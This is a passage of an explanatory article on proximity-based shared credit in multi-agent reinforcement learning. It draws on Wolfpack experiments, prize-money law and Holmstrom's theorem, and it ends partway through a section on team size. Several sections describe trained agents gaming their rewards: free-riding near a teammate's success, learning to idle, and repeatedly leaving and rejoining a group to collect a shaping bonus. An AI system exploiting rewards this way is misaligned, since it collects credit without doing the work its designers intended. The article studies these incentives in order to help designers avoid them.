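# Proximity-Based Shared Credit and Its Unintended Incentives in Multi-Agent Training

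## How a team of learning agents is rewarded

Proximity-based shared credit is a rule for rewarding AI agents that learn together. When the team has a success, every agent near it receives a reward, whatever that agent did. The rule is one way to handle credit assignment, the problem of deciding how much reward each agent, or each of its actions, should get for a team's success or failure. It is easy to build because it needs little more than the agents' positions, but it also rewards agents for standing near work that others do.

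Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes a loop in which the agent observes its environment, a rule called the policy picks an action, and the environment responds. A reward function assigns each action a number that depends on the situation. The sum of these numbers over an episode is the return, and training adjusts the policy to increase the expected return. Many versions shrink later rewards by a discount factor, so that a point now counts for more than a point in a hundred steps. The reward does not indicate which action led to it. If a robot gets a single point after 200 steps, the algorithm has to work out over many episodes which of those steps mattered.

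The standard model of several agents acting in one environment is the Markov game, which Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023) set out in full in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*. Each agent has its own actions and its own reward function, but the change in the environment and every agent's reward may depend on the joint action, which is the list of what all the agents did at that step. If the agents have identical reward functions, the game is fully cooperative. If their rewards differ and their interests partly conflict and partly coincide, the game is mixed-motive. In both kinds of game, agents face a difficulty that a lone agent does not, because the others are learning too. The same action can have a different outcome later because another agent's policy has changed.

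The designer of a team usually cares about a single team result, such as soups delivered, samples collected or traffic through the junctions. Training changes the agents to increase their rewards, which may not match that result. Tumer and Agogino (2002), in *Time-Extended Payoffs for Collectives of Autonomous Agents*, base their theory on this difference, with each agent improving its own payoff while the designer cares only about the performance of the whole. Even a single agent's reward can differ from what its designer wants. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat a reward function as only evidence of the designer's goal, because the designer wrote it with certain situations in mind and the agent will meet others.

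A team adds another way for rewards to go wrong, because a reward can describe success correctly and still go to the wrong agent. Du and colleagues give the example of football, where players who want only to win will pass whenever a pass makes a goal more likely. If players also get a cash bonus for each goal they score, some will shoot when they should have passed. The bonus is still roughly in line with winning, since goals help the team, but it changes which players shoot and which pass.

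Four payment rules cover most of the ground:

- An individual reward pays each agent only for what it achieves itself.
- A team reward pays every agent the same amount, computed from the result of the whole team.
- A proximity reward pays every agent within a set distance of a success, or pays more the closer the agent is.
- A contribution reward pays each agent according to how much the team's result depended on it.

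Presence credit is a more general form of the proximity rule that also works where agents have no physical location. It rewards an agent for having been part of a successful event or episode, which can mean being in the room, on the roster or in the conversation.

The designer of a team reward must also choose whether to give each agent the full amount or divide it among them. In Overcooked, a cooking game that researchers use to test coordination, a delivered soup is worth 20 points. A widely used training setup gives each of the two chefs all 20, whereas *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (Urgun and Gungor, 2026) gives each chef 10. If the agents receive no other rewards, the choice hardly matters, because halving every reward doesn't change the ranking of policies. It matters more when an agent also has individual bonuses or penalties. A personal bonus of 5 points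 for picking up a cooked soup equals a quarter of a chef's delivery reward if each chef gets 20 points, and half if each gets 10.

### Credit in the reward and credit in the learner

A designer can assign credit in the reward itself, by giving different agents different amounts, or can give the whole team one reward and let the learning algorithm estimate how much each agent contributed. Much of the research on cooperative agents uses the second approach. The difficulty is that when one agent does something useful while another gets in the way, both receive the same reward, and the reward alone is not enough to identify which of them was responsible for the result.

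The algorithms address this by learning to estimate information that the reward alone doesn't provide. Du and colleagues describe three of the best known. COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients) trains a critic, a network that estimates the expected return from any joint action. To calculate an agent's credit for an action, COMA takes the estimate for the team's actual joint action and subtracts the average estimate over the actions that agent could have taken, with the other agents' actions held fixed. VDN (value decomposition networks) gives each agent its own value estimate and trains the estimates so that their sum predicts the team's return. QMIX replaces the sum with a network whose output never falls when one agent's value rises, so each agent's own best action is also its part of the best joint action.

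These methods change how the agents learn but keep the team's result as the goal. If the credit estimates are bad, the agents learn slowly or settle on a poor policy, but the goal stays the same. Writing credit into the reward changes what each agent is trained to achieve. Proximity rewards do this, and the incentives they create come from that change.

Whether shared credit has any effect depends on the learning algorithm. Many cooperative algorithms optimise a single team reward, and if the agents' individual rewards are added together to produce it, the split is lost in the sum. Suppose a placed ingredient earns 6 points. Giving one chef 4.5 and the other 1.5 produces the same team reward as giving one chef all 6, so the algorithm receives the same data in both cases.

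Urgun and Gungor tested these two splits with a learner that keeps each agent's reward separate. In their kitchen, a counter divides the chefs, so a supplier on one side has to pass ingredients to a cook on the other. With the 4.5 and 1.5 split, the pair learned to work together and averaged about 68 points from deliveries. When all 6 points went to the cook, the total reward was the same, but the supplier stopped passing ingredients and the average fell to 0.4, with a drop in all five training runs. The experiment was small, with two agents and five runs, but the effect was about as large as it could be.

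Summing individual rewards into a team reward cancels the effect of a proximity rule only if the rule divides a fixed total among the agents. If every nearby agent instead receives the full reward, the total grows with the number of agents nearby, so the whole team has an incentive to gather.

### Alignment and learnability

Two properties help to judge any reward rule before training starts. Alignment, called factoredness in older literature, is how often a change in one agent's behaviour moves its own reward and the team's result in the same direction. Learnability is how strongly an agent's reward depends on its own behaviour compared with other agents' behaviour. Agogino and Tumer (2005) give a formula for each in *Multi-Agent Reward Analysis for Learning in Noisy Domains* and used the formulas to choose rewards for simulated rovers.

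Write *G* for the team's result and *g* for the reward of the agent in question. To measure alignment, start from some situation and list the alternatives in which this agent does something else and everyone else stays as they were. For each alternative, multiply the change in *g* by the change in *G*. The product is positive when both rose or both fell. Alignment is the share of alternatives with a positive product:

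$$\text{alignment} = \frac{\text{number of alternatives where } (\text{change in } g)\times(\text{change in } G) > 0}{\text{number of alternatives}}$$

A score of 1 means that the agent can never gain at the team's expense. Under the formula, a move that leaves *G* unchanged gives a product of zero and counts as a failure, even if the agent's reward is *G* itself. Agogino and Tumer nevertheless score the team reward at 1, which is correct if one excludes such moves from the count. The score then does not reflect cases where a rule rewards an agent for a move that neither helps nor harms the team.

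Reward rules that fail on alignment can look sensible. Urgun and Gungor studied a foraging task in which two agents had to collect each item of food together, and a hand-written rule rewarded each agent for getting closer to the food nearest to it. On some moves, an agent approached its own nearest item while the pair got further from the item both could reach soonest. The average reward for those moves was still positive, at 0.056.

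Learnability compares two changes in the agent's reward. First change only this agent's behaviour and note how far *g* moves. Then put this agent back, change everyone else's behaviour, and note how far *g* moves now. Learnability is the ratio, averaged over many alternatives:

$$\text{learnability} = \frac{\text{size of the change in } g \text{ when only this agent changes}}{\text{size of the change in } g \text{ when only the others change}}$$

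Learnability works like a signal-to-noise ratio. When an individual reward ignores the other agents, the ratio's denominator is zero, and Agogino and Tumer call the reward's learnability infinite.

A team reward passes the alignment test by definition, since *g* and *G* are the same number. Its weakness is learnability, which gets worse as the team grows. Suppose 400 agents each choose between a right and a wrong action, and the team reward is the fraction that chose right. An agent that corrects its mistake raises the reward by 1/400. If the other 399 are still choosing at random, their choices will typically shift the reward by about 14/400 from one trial to the next, so it takes many trials to detect the effect of one agent's improvement.

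How many trials? In 2005 Bagnell and Ng, in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, proved a lower bound with exactly this kind of problem. Each trial returns one number, and with *n* agents that number can take only *n* + 1 values. After *m* trials there are at most (*n* + 1)<sup>*m*</sup> possible records, and a deterministic algorithm can produce at most one policy from each. But there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible lists of right actions, and any single policy does well on only a tiny share of them. To have a good policy available for every list, the algorithm needs at least about 0.32*n* / ln(*n* + 1) trials, which is close to linear growth in the number of agents. (Randomised algorithms fare no better.)

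Bagnell and Ng give the example of a city with 100,000 traffic lights and one trial a day. They estimate that learning would take roughly 100,000 days, but that figure ignores the logarithm in their bound. The bound itself guarantees only that learning takes at least about 2,800 days, or seven and a half years. With individual rewards, two days would be enough, because every light could try one action, then the other, and keep the better. Bagnell and Ng also proved that in a wider class of problems, where each agent directly affects only a few neighbours, individual rewards can make the number of trials grow only logarithmically with the number of agents.

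The hard example is a worst case for the team reward and a very favorable case for individual rewards, because no light in it affects any other. In practice, agents trained on the team reward often learn to do well eventually. *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems* reports a simulation in which agents choose which night to visit a bar that is only pleasant at the right attendance. Agents trained on the team reward reached the best possible result, but they took more than 4 times as long as agents trained on a contribution reward in one version, and more than 30 times as long in another.

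Recent results show the same tension, and neither kind of reward is clearly better. *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (Le and Ta, 2026) compares individual rewards with a team reward (the sum of all the individual rewards, given in full to each agent) across six foraging scenarios. With a learner that trains each agent independently, individual rewards scored 0.66 and the team reward 0.68. With a learner that shares a central critic, individual rewards scored 0.58 and the team reward 0.77. In a separate task, the team reward did well with few agents but fell behind as the number of agents grew. The paper's own method, which credits an agent with a teammate's reward only from the moment the agent could have influenced it, scored 0.89 and 0.85 on the foraging scenarios.

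In general, no reward rule can be both perfectly learnable and perfectly aligned with what helps the team, as *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* points out. A perfectly learnable reward depends only on the agent's own behaviour. But whether that behaviour helps the team usually depends on what the other agents do, and a reward that ignores them cannot reflect this. The practical aim is therefore a rule that scores high on both.

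### Three agents and two sites

A small example lets the reader compare the reward rules by hand. Three agents each go to either site A, which is worth 12, or site B, which is worth 3. The team's result is the total value of the sites that at least one agent visits, so a second or third agent at the same site adds nothing.

The three agents can divide themselves between sites A and B in eight ways. If all three go to A, the team earns 12, and if all three go to B, it earns 3. In the other six arrangements, each site has at least one agent and the team earns 15, the highest possible total.

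Two agents are enough for that, so there is always one to spare. With two agents at A and one at B, either agent at A could move to B and the total would stay at 15. If the agent at B moved to A instead, the total would fall by 3.

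## Paying every agent near a success

A proximity reward has three parts: an event that triggers it, a distance and an amount. In a hunting game, the event might be a predator touching its prey. At that moment the program measures how far each agent is from the prey, and every agent within a set radius receives the reward, even one that was walking the other way. If $d_i$ is the distance of agent $i$ from the event, $\rho$ is the radius and $w$ is the amount, the reward is

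$$r_i = \begin{cases} w & \text{if } d_i \le \rho \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Some designers replace the sharp cutoff with a reward that shrinks with distance. Under $w/(1+d_i)$, an agent at the site of the success gets the full reward, an agent one step away gets half, and an agent three steps away gets a quarter. Some simulated rovers likewise earn more for observing a target from closer up. Presence credit does not depend on distance, as when every language model in an episode receives the same reward for the final answer.

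With a radius of zero, only agents on the exact spot receive a reward, which is close to an individual reward, while a radius as wide as the map makes the rule a team reward. The version of the hunting game Simple_Tag in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) uses a team reward. When any predator touches the prey, all the predators receive a reward, wherever they are.

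### Full, divided and growing payments

The amount *w* can depend on how many agents are inside the radius. Suppose a success is worth *V* and *k* agents are inside the radius. The designer can give each of them the full *V*, divide *V* among them, or give each an amount that grows with *k*. The table applies these three rules to site A from the earlier example, which is worth 12 to the team however many agents go there.

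| Payment | Each agent gets | Total paid | Total at site A with 1, 2 and 3 agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full | *V* | *kV* | 12, 24, 36 |
| Divided | *V*/*k* | *V* | 12, 12, 12 |
| Growing | *kV* | *k*²*V* | 12, 48, 108 |

Only the divided payment keeps the total equal to what the team produced, a property called budget balance. With two agents at A and one at B, the team produces 15, but the agents receive a total of 27 under the full payment. If the agent at B joins the others, the team's output falls to 12 but the total paid rises to 36. Under the growing payment, the same move raises the total from 51 to 108. A payment that shrinks with distance also lacks budget balance unless the designer scales the shares to add up to *V*.

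All three payments are in current use. *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (2026) uses the full payment in a game with two predators and two prey on a small grid. A predator receives 100 points for each step it shares a cell with a captured prey, so two predators on the same prey receive 200 between them. The prey stays in play after its capture, so they can receive the points again on the next step if they are still in its cell.

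*Distributed Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Networked Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) instead splits the reward for each capture equally among the predators standing on the prey's cell at that moment. Its 20 predators hunt 10 prey on an 8-by-8 grid.

*A General Learning Framework for Open Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Rahman, Carlucho and colleagues, 2023) trains one hunter to work with unfamiliar teammates in a version of the game Wolfpack where the reward for a capture grows with the number of hunters next to the prey. A capture needs at least two hunters next to the prey. If the trained hunter is one of them, it earns 2 points for each hunter there, so 4 points in a pair and 6 in a group of three. If every hunter earned at that rate, adding a third would raise the total from 8 to 18 for the same prey. The trained hunter also loses half a point whenever it stands next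 to a prey alone.

If a success really is worth more when more agents are there, the larger total reward is justified. But the designer has to know in advance whether this is true, because the rule gives the larger reward either way.

### Why designers use it

The simplest reason to reward every agent near a success is that it takes little computation, only one distance check per agent. To measure an agent's contribution, the designer would have to estimate what the team would have achieved without it, which takes extra simulation or a trained model.

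Proximity rewards also arrive early in training, when agents move mostly at random and seldom succeed. *SCoUT* (2026) uses a pursuit game with up to 100 pursuers and 40 evaders on a 60-by-60 map. The only reward, which the paper describes as very sparse, is 5 points for each pursuer that takes part in surrounding an evader. A wider radius makes rewards more frequent. On a 10-by-10 grid, an agent in a random cell has a 1% chance of being exactly where a teammate succeeds, but a 25% chance of being within three steps if the success happens near the middle. The wider radius gives the learner 25 times as many rewards, but the agent receives them without having helped.

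Many designers go further and reward agents for approaching a target before any success has occurred. The 2026 study with the divided payment adds a bonus proportional to how much closer a predator has moved to its nearest prey. *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* uses a standard form of this idea, potential-based reward shaping. It gives each position a score, here minus the distance to the nearest prey, and adds

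$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for each move, where $\Phi(s)$ is the score before the move, $\Phi(s')$ is the score after it and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. If $\gamma$ is close to 1, moving from five cells away to four earns about 1 point, and moving back costs about 1 point. An agent therefore can't build up a large reward by stepping back and forth.

In *Investigating Relational State Abstraction in Collaborative MARL*, Utke, Houssineau and Montana (2024) removed the bonus rewards for being near the prey from their version of Wolfpack and wrote that this significantly weakened the learning signal. Their experiments compare algorithms only under the sparser reward, so they do not measure how much the bonus helps. Several algorithms still did reasonably well, which suggests that the bonus is useful but not necessary in this game.

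Rewarding only position can also go wrong. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Pursuit using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, de Souza, Newbury and colleagues (2021) trained teams of up to eight pursuers to catch a target that could be faster than they were. To get the pursuers to spread out around the target, they rewarded only the quality of the formation in early experiments. The pursuers formed up well but made no attempt to catch the target. The final design added a penalty that grew with each pursuer's distance from the target. It also gave separate rewards to the pursuer that made the capture and to its helpers, with the captor's reward intended to be larger.

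The best argument for proximity rewards is that an agent near a success has often helped bring it about. If pursuers have to surround an evader, a pursuer beside it is probably blocking a way out. The argument is strongest when exactly as many agents are present as the task needs. In the game of Rahman and colleagues, when two hunters are beside the prey, neither could leave without undoing the capture. With three, any one of them could leave and the other two would still catch the prey, yet each hunter receives a higher reward than with two.

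### Wolfpack

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) used the original Wolfpack, the best-known experiment with a proximity reward, to study when selfish learners cooperate. Two wolves chase a prey around a grid. When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within the capture radius receives a reward, which is higher if both are there. The paper justifies the higher reward by supposing that two wolves can guard the carcass from scavengers, which might take it from a lone wolf.

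Each wolf learned independently, with its own neural network and reward, and treated the other wolf as part of the environment. Leibo and colleagues varied the capture radius and the group bonus, which is the reward for a joint capture relative to a lone one, and measured the average number of wolves per capture. This average rose with a larger radius and with a larger bonus, and the researchers took the increase as a sign of more cooperation.

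The result for the bonus is easier to interpret than the result for the radius. A wider radius includes more wolves even if neither wolf changes its behaviour, so some of the increase could come from the measurement. A bigger bonus doesn't change the radius, so a rise in the count means the wolves were closer together when one of them touched the prey.

Leibo and colleagues also describe two ways of hunting together that emerged in training. Sometimes the wolves found each other first and then went after the prey as a pair. Other times, one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner before capturing it. The waiting is good evidence that the wolves had learned something about each other, since a wolf that waits passes up a reward it could take at once. Wolves with larger networks also made fewer lone captures. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to pack hunting being harder than hunting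 alone, because a pack hunter has to take its partner's position into account.

However, wolves per capture only counts the wolves inside the radius, so it can't distinguish a wolf that cut off the prey's escape from one that stood nearby while its partner did the chasing. One wolf's touch is enough for a capture, so the second wolf may add nothing to the hunt itself. Its value comes from the scavengers, which exist only as a higher number in the reward. Standing nearby is a contribution by definition if the designer accepts the scavenger rationale, but it is idleness if the real task has no scavengers, and the count would be the same in both cases.

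The experiment also shows that paying both wolves for a joint capture does not remove the conflict between them. Leibo and colleagues counted wolves trained with a large radius and bonus as cooperators and those trained with a small radius and bonus as defectors. They paired the wolves in every combination, let them hunt, and averaged the rewards to fill in a two-by-two payoff table. Different settings produced tables that matched each of three classic social dilemmas, which are games where mutual cooperation beats mutual defection but an agent still has a reason to defect.

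An agent may defect out of greed, when it does better by defecting against a cooperator than by cooperating with it, or out of fear, when cooperating with a defector is worse than defecting too. A pack hunter, for example, might fear waiting beside the prey for a partner that has gone hunting alone. Chicken involves only greed, the stag hunt only fear, and the prisoner's dilemma both. In a stag hunt, two wolves that already hunt together have no reason to stop, so the designer mainly has to get them started. In the other two games, each wolf gains by defecting even if its partner keeps cooperating.

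### Paying agents to stay close together

A proximity reward can also be centred on other agents instead of on a success. In *Reputation-Filtered Reward Reshaping*, Raissouni, Bekhti and colleagues (2025) trained hunters to capture a prey by surrounding it completely, while saving their batteries. Each hunter sees only the area around it and learns partly from assessments shared with its neighbours, so a hunter that wanders off loses useful information. To keep the hunters connected, a bonus rewards each one for the density of other hunters in its view, which is the number of neighbours divided by the area it can see. The bonus uses the same shaping formula as before, with density as the score, so a hunter gains reward by moving towards others and loses reward by moving away.

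In a 12-by-12 grid with 23 hunters and 22 prey, the full method reached a peak of 96 prey captured. An older method in which agents evaluate their peers reached 90, and independent learners reached 64. These gains can't all be attributed to the density bonus, because the full method also filters the shared assessments by each neighbour's reputation. But when Raissouni and colleagues tested the parts separately, they found that adding the density bonus to the reputation filter improved learning.

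This setting favours gathering, though, because hunters can catch a prey only by surrounding it as a group. The hunters and prey together could also fill nearly a third of the grid, so a hunter that stays with the others is seldom far from a prey. On a large map with scattered prey, the same bonus would pull hunters away from places where they are needed.

During the exploration phase of training, Raissouni and colleagues keep the bonus for moving towards other agents but drop the penalty for moving away. This weakens the protection that the shaping formula normally gives, because an agent could repeatedly leave the group and collect a bonus each time it returns. The bonus shrinks as the agent builds up successful encounters with its neighbours, which limits the gain but doesn't reverse it.

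### Ships in sight of a capture

Naval law used a proximity reward for well over a century, and judges recorded why they adopted it and where it failed. When a warship captured an enemy vessel, the proceeds of the sale, called prize money, could go partly or wholly to the captors. English statutes gave prizes to "the takers", and the courts extended this to any of the king's ships that was in sight at the time. In *The Cherokee* (1863), the US federal judge Sprague explained that it was often impossible to settle whether a ship at some distance had contributed to a capture, and that each case would have brought litigation. The courts therefore presumed that a ship in sight had encouraged the captor and intimidated the enemy. Designers use proximity rewards today for two of the same reasons, which are that the rule is easy to apply and that being close usually helps.

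Congress copied the rule in 1800 and divided the payment equally among the ships. Each extra ship in sight therefore reduced the captor's share, which gave the captor a reason to contest weak claims. If every recipient gets the full payment instead, nobody loses anything when a bystander collects.

In 1862 Congress replaced "in sight" with "within signal distance", which took a lot of work to check. In November 1863 the steamer *Niphon* captured a blockade runner alone and in the dark off North Carolina, and four other navy ships claimed a share. Sprague recounts in *The Ella & Anna* (1864) that none of them had heard the *Niphon*'s seven gunshots or knew of the capture before daylight. He went through the evidence of forty witnesses to work out where each ship had been, and six naval officers gave opinions on how far away a signal lamp could be read. All four claimants got nothing, because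 even the nearest had been at least eight miles away, which was too far.

A distance rule can also leave out ships that helped. In the *Cherokee* case, the steamer *Flag* spotted the escaping vessel first, fired at it and sent up a rocket. Another ship then chased the vessel and captured it 35 miles away. Sprague held that the other ships, including the *Flag*, did not become joint captors just by belonging to the same blockade.

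Courts soon added a test of whether a ship could have helped. In *Rice v. Taylor* (1779), a captain named Rice claimed a share in the Admiralty Court for the District of Pennsylvania. He had watched the fight from behind a sandbar five or six miles away, with two British warships in between. He reported that the American captain had lost, and only learned some days later that the American had won. The court rejected his claim because he plainly could not have joined the battle. Congress wrote a similar condition into law in 1864, when it required navy ships within signal distance to be "able to render effective aid if required".

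The federal judge Lowell, in *The Selma* (1865), applied the same idea to the Battle of Mobile Bay. Some ships of the Union fleet were within signal distance of the captures, but forts and obstructions kept them out of the bay, so he gave them no share. A judge in Louisiana had divided the proceeds of another ship taken in the same battle among the whole fleet. But Lowell thought that in a general battle, courts should presume each ship had done its duty, even if that duty was to wait, rather than examine what every ship did.

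English law was stricter when a payment was meant to encourage effort. Head-money was a bounty based on the number of people aboard an enemy warship, and Lowell notes that being in sight was not enough to earn it. A ship had to prove that its presence or help contributed to the surrender, so it could share in the prize and still be refused the bounty.

The courts also treated privateers, privately owned ships licensed to attack the enemy, differently from the king's ships. The Pennsylvania court would have given a privateer in sight a share if it had been able to fight, but the English rule that Sprague describes excluded privateers altogether. A court could presume that a king's ship would assist because it had a duty to, but a privateer had no such duty, so its presence was poor evidence that it meant to help. An agent in training is more like the privateer, because it has no orders apart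 from its reward, and it receives the same proximity reward whether it joins the fight or watches.

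## Free-riding on the work of others

A privateer that only watched a fight took no risk, but a generous rule could still give it part of the prize. Economists call it free-riding when someone takes a share of a reward and leaves the effort or risk to others. An agent in training can also stop working because a teammate learned faster, even when work carries no penalty. Researchers often call both kinds of agent lazy, but the causes differ, and a reward that gets a free-rider to work may not help an agent that never learned how.

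### A private cost and a shared gain

In the earlier example, three agents choose between site A, worth 12 points, and site B, worth 3. Suppose all three are at A, and travelling to B burns fuel that takes 2 points from the traveller's own reward. If one agent goes, the team's result rises by 3 points and the traveller loses 2, for a net gain of 1.

If the three agents divide the team reward equally, each receives a third. An agent that goes to B then gains 1 point but loses 2 by making the trip, so it does better by staying at A. If each agent instead receives the full team reward, the agent gains 3 points and loses 2, so it goes. The trip benefits the agent only if its share of the extra 3 points is more than two thirds, which is impossible under equal division in a team of two or more.

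The full reward is enough to get an agent to go to B, but each agent would still prefer that another went, because it gains 1 by going itself and 3 if someone else goes. Once one agent is at B, a second would add nothing and lose 2 by going, so the others stay put. The agents therefore need a way to decide who goes. If they have none and each goes to B with the same probability, going and staying are equally good when that probability is about 14%, and B then stays empty in about 64% of trials. Identical copies of one policy that all receive the same observations cannot escape this, but agents that learn separately can, because chance differences early in training may lead one of them to become the regular visitor.

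### Holmstrom's theorem

A cleverer division would not solve the problem. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, proved that under certain premises no way of dividing a team's output gives every member the right incentive. (Moral hazard is the economists' term for the temptation to slack when others bear part of the loss.) Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, a set of lecture notes on the result, works through the proof. It has three main premises:

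- Only the team's total output is visible, so an agent's payment can depend on that total and on nothing else.
- Each agent bears the cost of its own effort and cares about its payment minus that cost.
- The payments always add up to exactly the output, which is budget balance.

Two further assumptions in the notes are that more effort always raises output, though never at an increasing rate, and that each further unit of effort costs an agent at least as much as the last. The best plan is the set of efforts that maximises output minus the agents' total costs, and it must require some effort from every agent. The theorem is that the best plan is not an equilibrium under any payment rule satisfying these premises, because at least one agent could gain by changing only its own effort.

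To see why, suppose the agents are following the best plan and one slackens slightly, reducing output by a small amount ε. At the best plan, the last bit of effort costs about as much as it produces, so the agent saves about ε. Its payment must fall by at least that much to deter it from slackening. But nobody can tell who slackened, so the rule must cut all *n* agents' payments by that amount. Total payments would then fall by about *n*ε, whereas budget balance allows them to fall by only ε, so no rule can meet both requirements when there are two or more agents.

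If the payments change smoothly with output, the contradiction fits in one line. Write $s_i(x)$ for agent $i$'s payment when output is $x$, and $x^*$ for the output of the best plan. The right incentives and budget balance require, respectively,

$$s_i'(x^*) = 1 \ \text{ for every agent } i, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i'(x^*) = 1$$

Border calls this version a "fake proof" because a payment rule may have jumps. The argument from a small fall in output also covers rules with jumps.

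By the theorem, a divided reward falls short of the best plan, but it can still do some good. Suppose three agents produce an output equal to the sum of their efforts, and an effort of *a* carries a penalty of *a*²/2. Under the best plan, each agent supplies an effort of 1, so the team produces 3 with a total penalty of 1.5, leaving a surplus of 1.5. If each agent receives a third of the output, it supplies an effort of only 1/3. The team then produces 1 with a total penalty of 0.17, and the surplus falls to 0.83. Without any reward, the agents would make no effort and the surplus would be zero.

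Holmstrom's remedy is to drop budget balance. Someone outside the team, such as the owner of a firm, promises each agent a bonus if output reaches the target and nothing if it falls short. In the example, a bonus of 0.9 each for an output of 3 is enough, because an agent that slackens saves at most 0.5 and loses 0.9. The owner keeps the remaining 0.3, or all the output if the team misses the target. Holmstrom argued that this gives firms with a separate owner an advantage over partnerships, which share out everything they make. But the scheme has a second equilibrium in which nobody works, because one agent acting alone would have to supply an effort of 3, at a cost of 4.5, to earn its 0.9.

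Other economists looked for ways to keep the budget balanced. *Joint Production in Teams* relaxes the premise that only a single total is visible, and shows that a balanced rule can nearly always support the best plan if output has enough separate measures. With three agents that each choose one kind of effort, two measures are enough. *A New Solution for the Moral Hazard Problem in Team Production* instead makes teams compete. The team that contributes least pays the team that contributes most, in proportion to the difference, so the payments cancel out across teams. In a laboratory experiment with people, contributions came close to the best possible level.

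Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, showed that schemes that break the budget can fail when agents dislike risk. He also studied a "massacre" contract, which keeps the budget balanced by punishing every agent but one when output is low. It can support the best plan in more cases than any other balanced contract. Standard reinforcement learning maximises the expected return, so its agents are indifferent to risk, and the massacre contract affects them only through their average payments. Those averages still have to add up to the output, so the theorem applies again.

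### Which premises hold for trained agents

Training doesn't require budget balance, the condition that the agents' rewards add up to the team's output. A firm can't pay each of three workers the full value of what they produced together, but a reward in a simulation is only a number, so a designer can give every agent the full team result. Each agent's reward then rises by 1 when output rises by 1, as the best plan requires. Budget balance applies again if the designer chooses to divide the reward, or if the agents belong to different owners who are sharing real money.

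The premise about visibility is only partly true. The training program can log every action, so no agent can hide what it did, but the log does not record how much each action helped the team. A designer who knew this could reward useful work directly. Some rewards are based on an estimate of each agent's effect on the result, which removes much of the incentive to free-ride, but a proximity reward uses only the positions in the log.

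A trained agent doesn't get tired, so effort has a downside for it only if the effort lowers its own reward. This usually happens through penalties for energy, time, or tokens (the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes). *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kapoor, 2018) mentions a common time penalty, a reward of −1 until the agent reaches its objective. Effort can also keep an agent from collecting rewards elsewhere.

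The designer also decides whether fuel is deducted from the traveller's reward or the team's result. If the 2 points of fuel come out of the team's result, a trip to B raises that result by 1. An agent that receives a third of the result gains 0.33 whether it makes the trip or a teammate does, so it has no reason to leave the trip to others. This removes the incentive to free-ride even when the result is divided equally. The drawback is lower learnability, since each agent's reward now also varies with its teammates' fuel use.

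### The lazy agent

Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) named the lazy-agent problem in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*. In their example, a football team of two players receives a reward for each goal. One player happens to improve sooner and scores with half its shots, while the other scores with a tenth.

To learn, the weaker player has to explore by trying actions whose value is uncertain. But each shot it tries uses up a chance that its teammate could have taken, and the average reward from that chance drops from 0.5 to 0.1. The weaker player's shots do lower the team's reward, so the algorithm makes them rarer. With less practice, the weaker player stays weak, and its next attempt looks just as harmful. Meanwhile, its teammate takes more shots and keeps improving. Training can settle with only one active player, even if two good scorers would win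 more games.

This can happen without any penalty that falls on the player alone, and larger rewards do not prevent it. If each goal is worth ten times as much, the comparison becomes 5 against 1, and the algorithm still discourages the weaker player from shooting. The credit is correct, because at its present level of skill the weaker player hurts the team by shooting. Even a perfect measure of its contribution would therefore discourage it. To improve, it needs a chance to practise while its attempts are still bad.

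Descriptions of laziness often blur this distinction. Mao, Gong and Xiao (2020), in *Reward Design in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Packet Routing*, write that a team reward leaves lazy agents with "no desire to optimize their policies", which sounds like the strategic problem. Ayvaz, Cheng and Hao (2023), in *Potential-based Credit Assignment for Cooperative RL-based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, use "laziness" for agents that behave badly but receive a reward because others behaved well. This usage describes the reward an agent receives and leaves open whether the agent does any work.

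Sunehag and colleagues describe the football mechanism for a centralised learner, which treats the team as one large agent and picks everyone's actions together. Agents that each learn on their own from a team reward have a related problem, because many of their rewards come from things a teammate did out of sight. An agent that can't tell what caused those rewards may learn to repeat whatever it was doing when they arrived.

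The researchers compared centralised learners, separate learners and value decomposition on seven two-player tasks, with ten training runs for each. In one game, Fetch, the agents cross a map to pick up items and carry them back. A pick-up earns the team 3 points and a delivery 5, and the best plan is to alternate, so that one agent reaches the pick-up point as the other gets home. Value decomposition did much better overall than either alternative. Under value decomposition, the agents' value estimates must add up to a prediction of the team's return, so one agent's estimate can account for the rewards that agent brings about, which leaves less noise in the other's. This happened in Fetch, where each agent's estimate rose before its own deliveries, although the game rewarded only the team as a whole.

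Value decomposition alone still produced a lazy agent on the Fetch map with a single corridor, where a clumsy agent can block its partner. The agents learned this task perfectly when Sunehag and colleagues gave them the same network weights and a label identifying each agent's role. Sharing weights addresses the cause of the laziness, because whatever one agent learns the other can do at once, and neither falls behind. But shared weights caused trouble in a game where one agent's rewards were ten times larger than the other's. The comparison uses team scores, which can't distinguish an idle partner from one that tries and fails.

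Later algorithms mostly changed how the individual estimates combine. *Learning to Coordinate via Multiple Graph Neural Networks* (2021) describes VDN and its successors QMIX and QTRAN as relying on the same condition, individual-global-max, which requires each agent's own best action to be its part of the best joint action. QMIX combines the estimates more flexibly than VDN does, so it can handle tasks where the agents' contributions don't simply add. The condition makes the agents' choices consistent with the team's estimate, but the estimate can still be wrong. If the weaker player has mostly missed in training, the team's estimate will be highest when that player stands aside, and the condition will still hold. The same imbalance can appear in teams of language models.

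### Whether larger teams make it worse

A larger team dilutes each agent's share of a divided reward and its influence on the result, but Radke, Larson and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* that the first few teammates help. Their agents learn separately, and each receives an equal share of the sum of the team's individual rewards.

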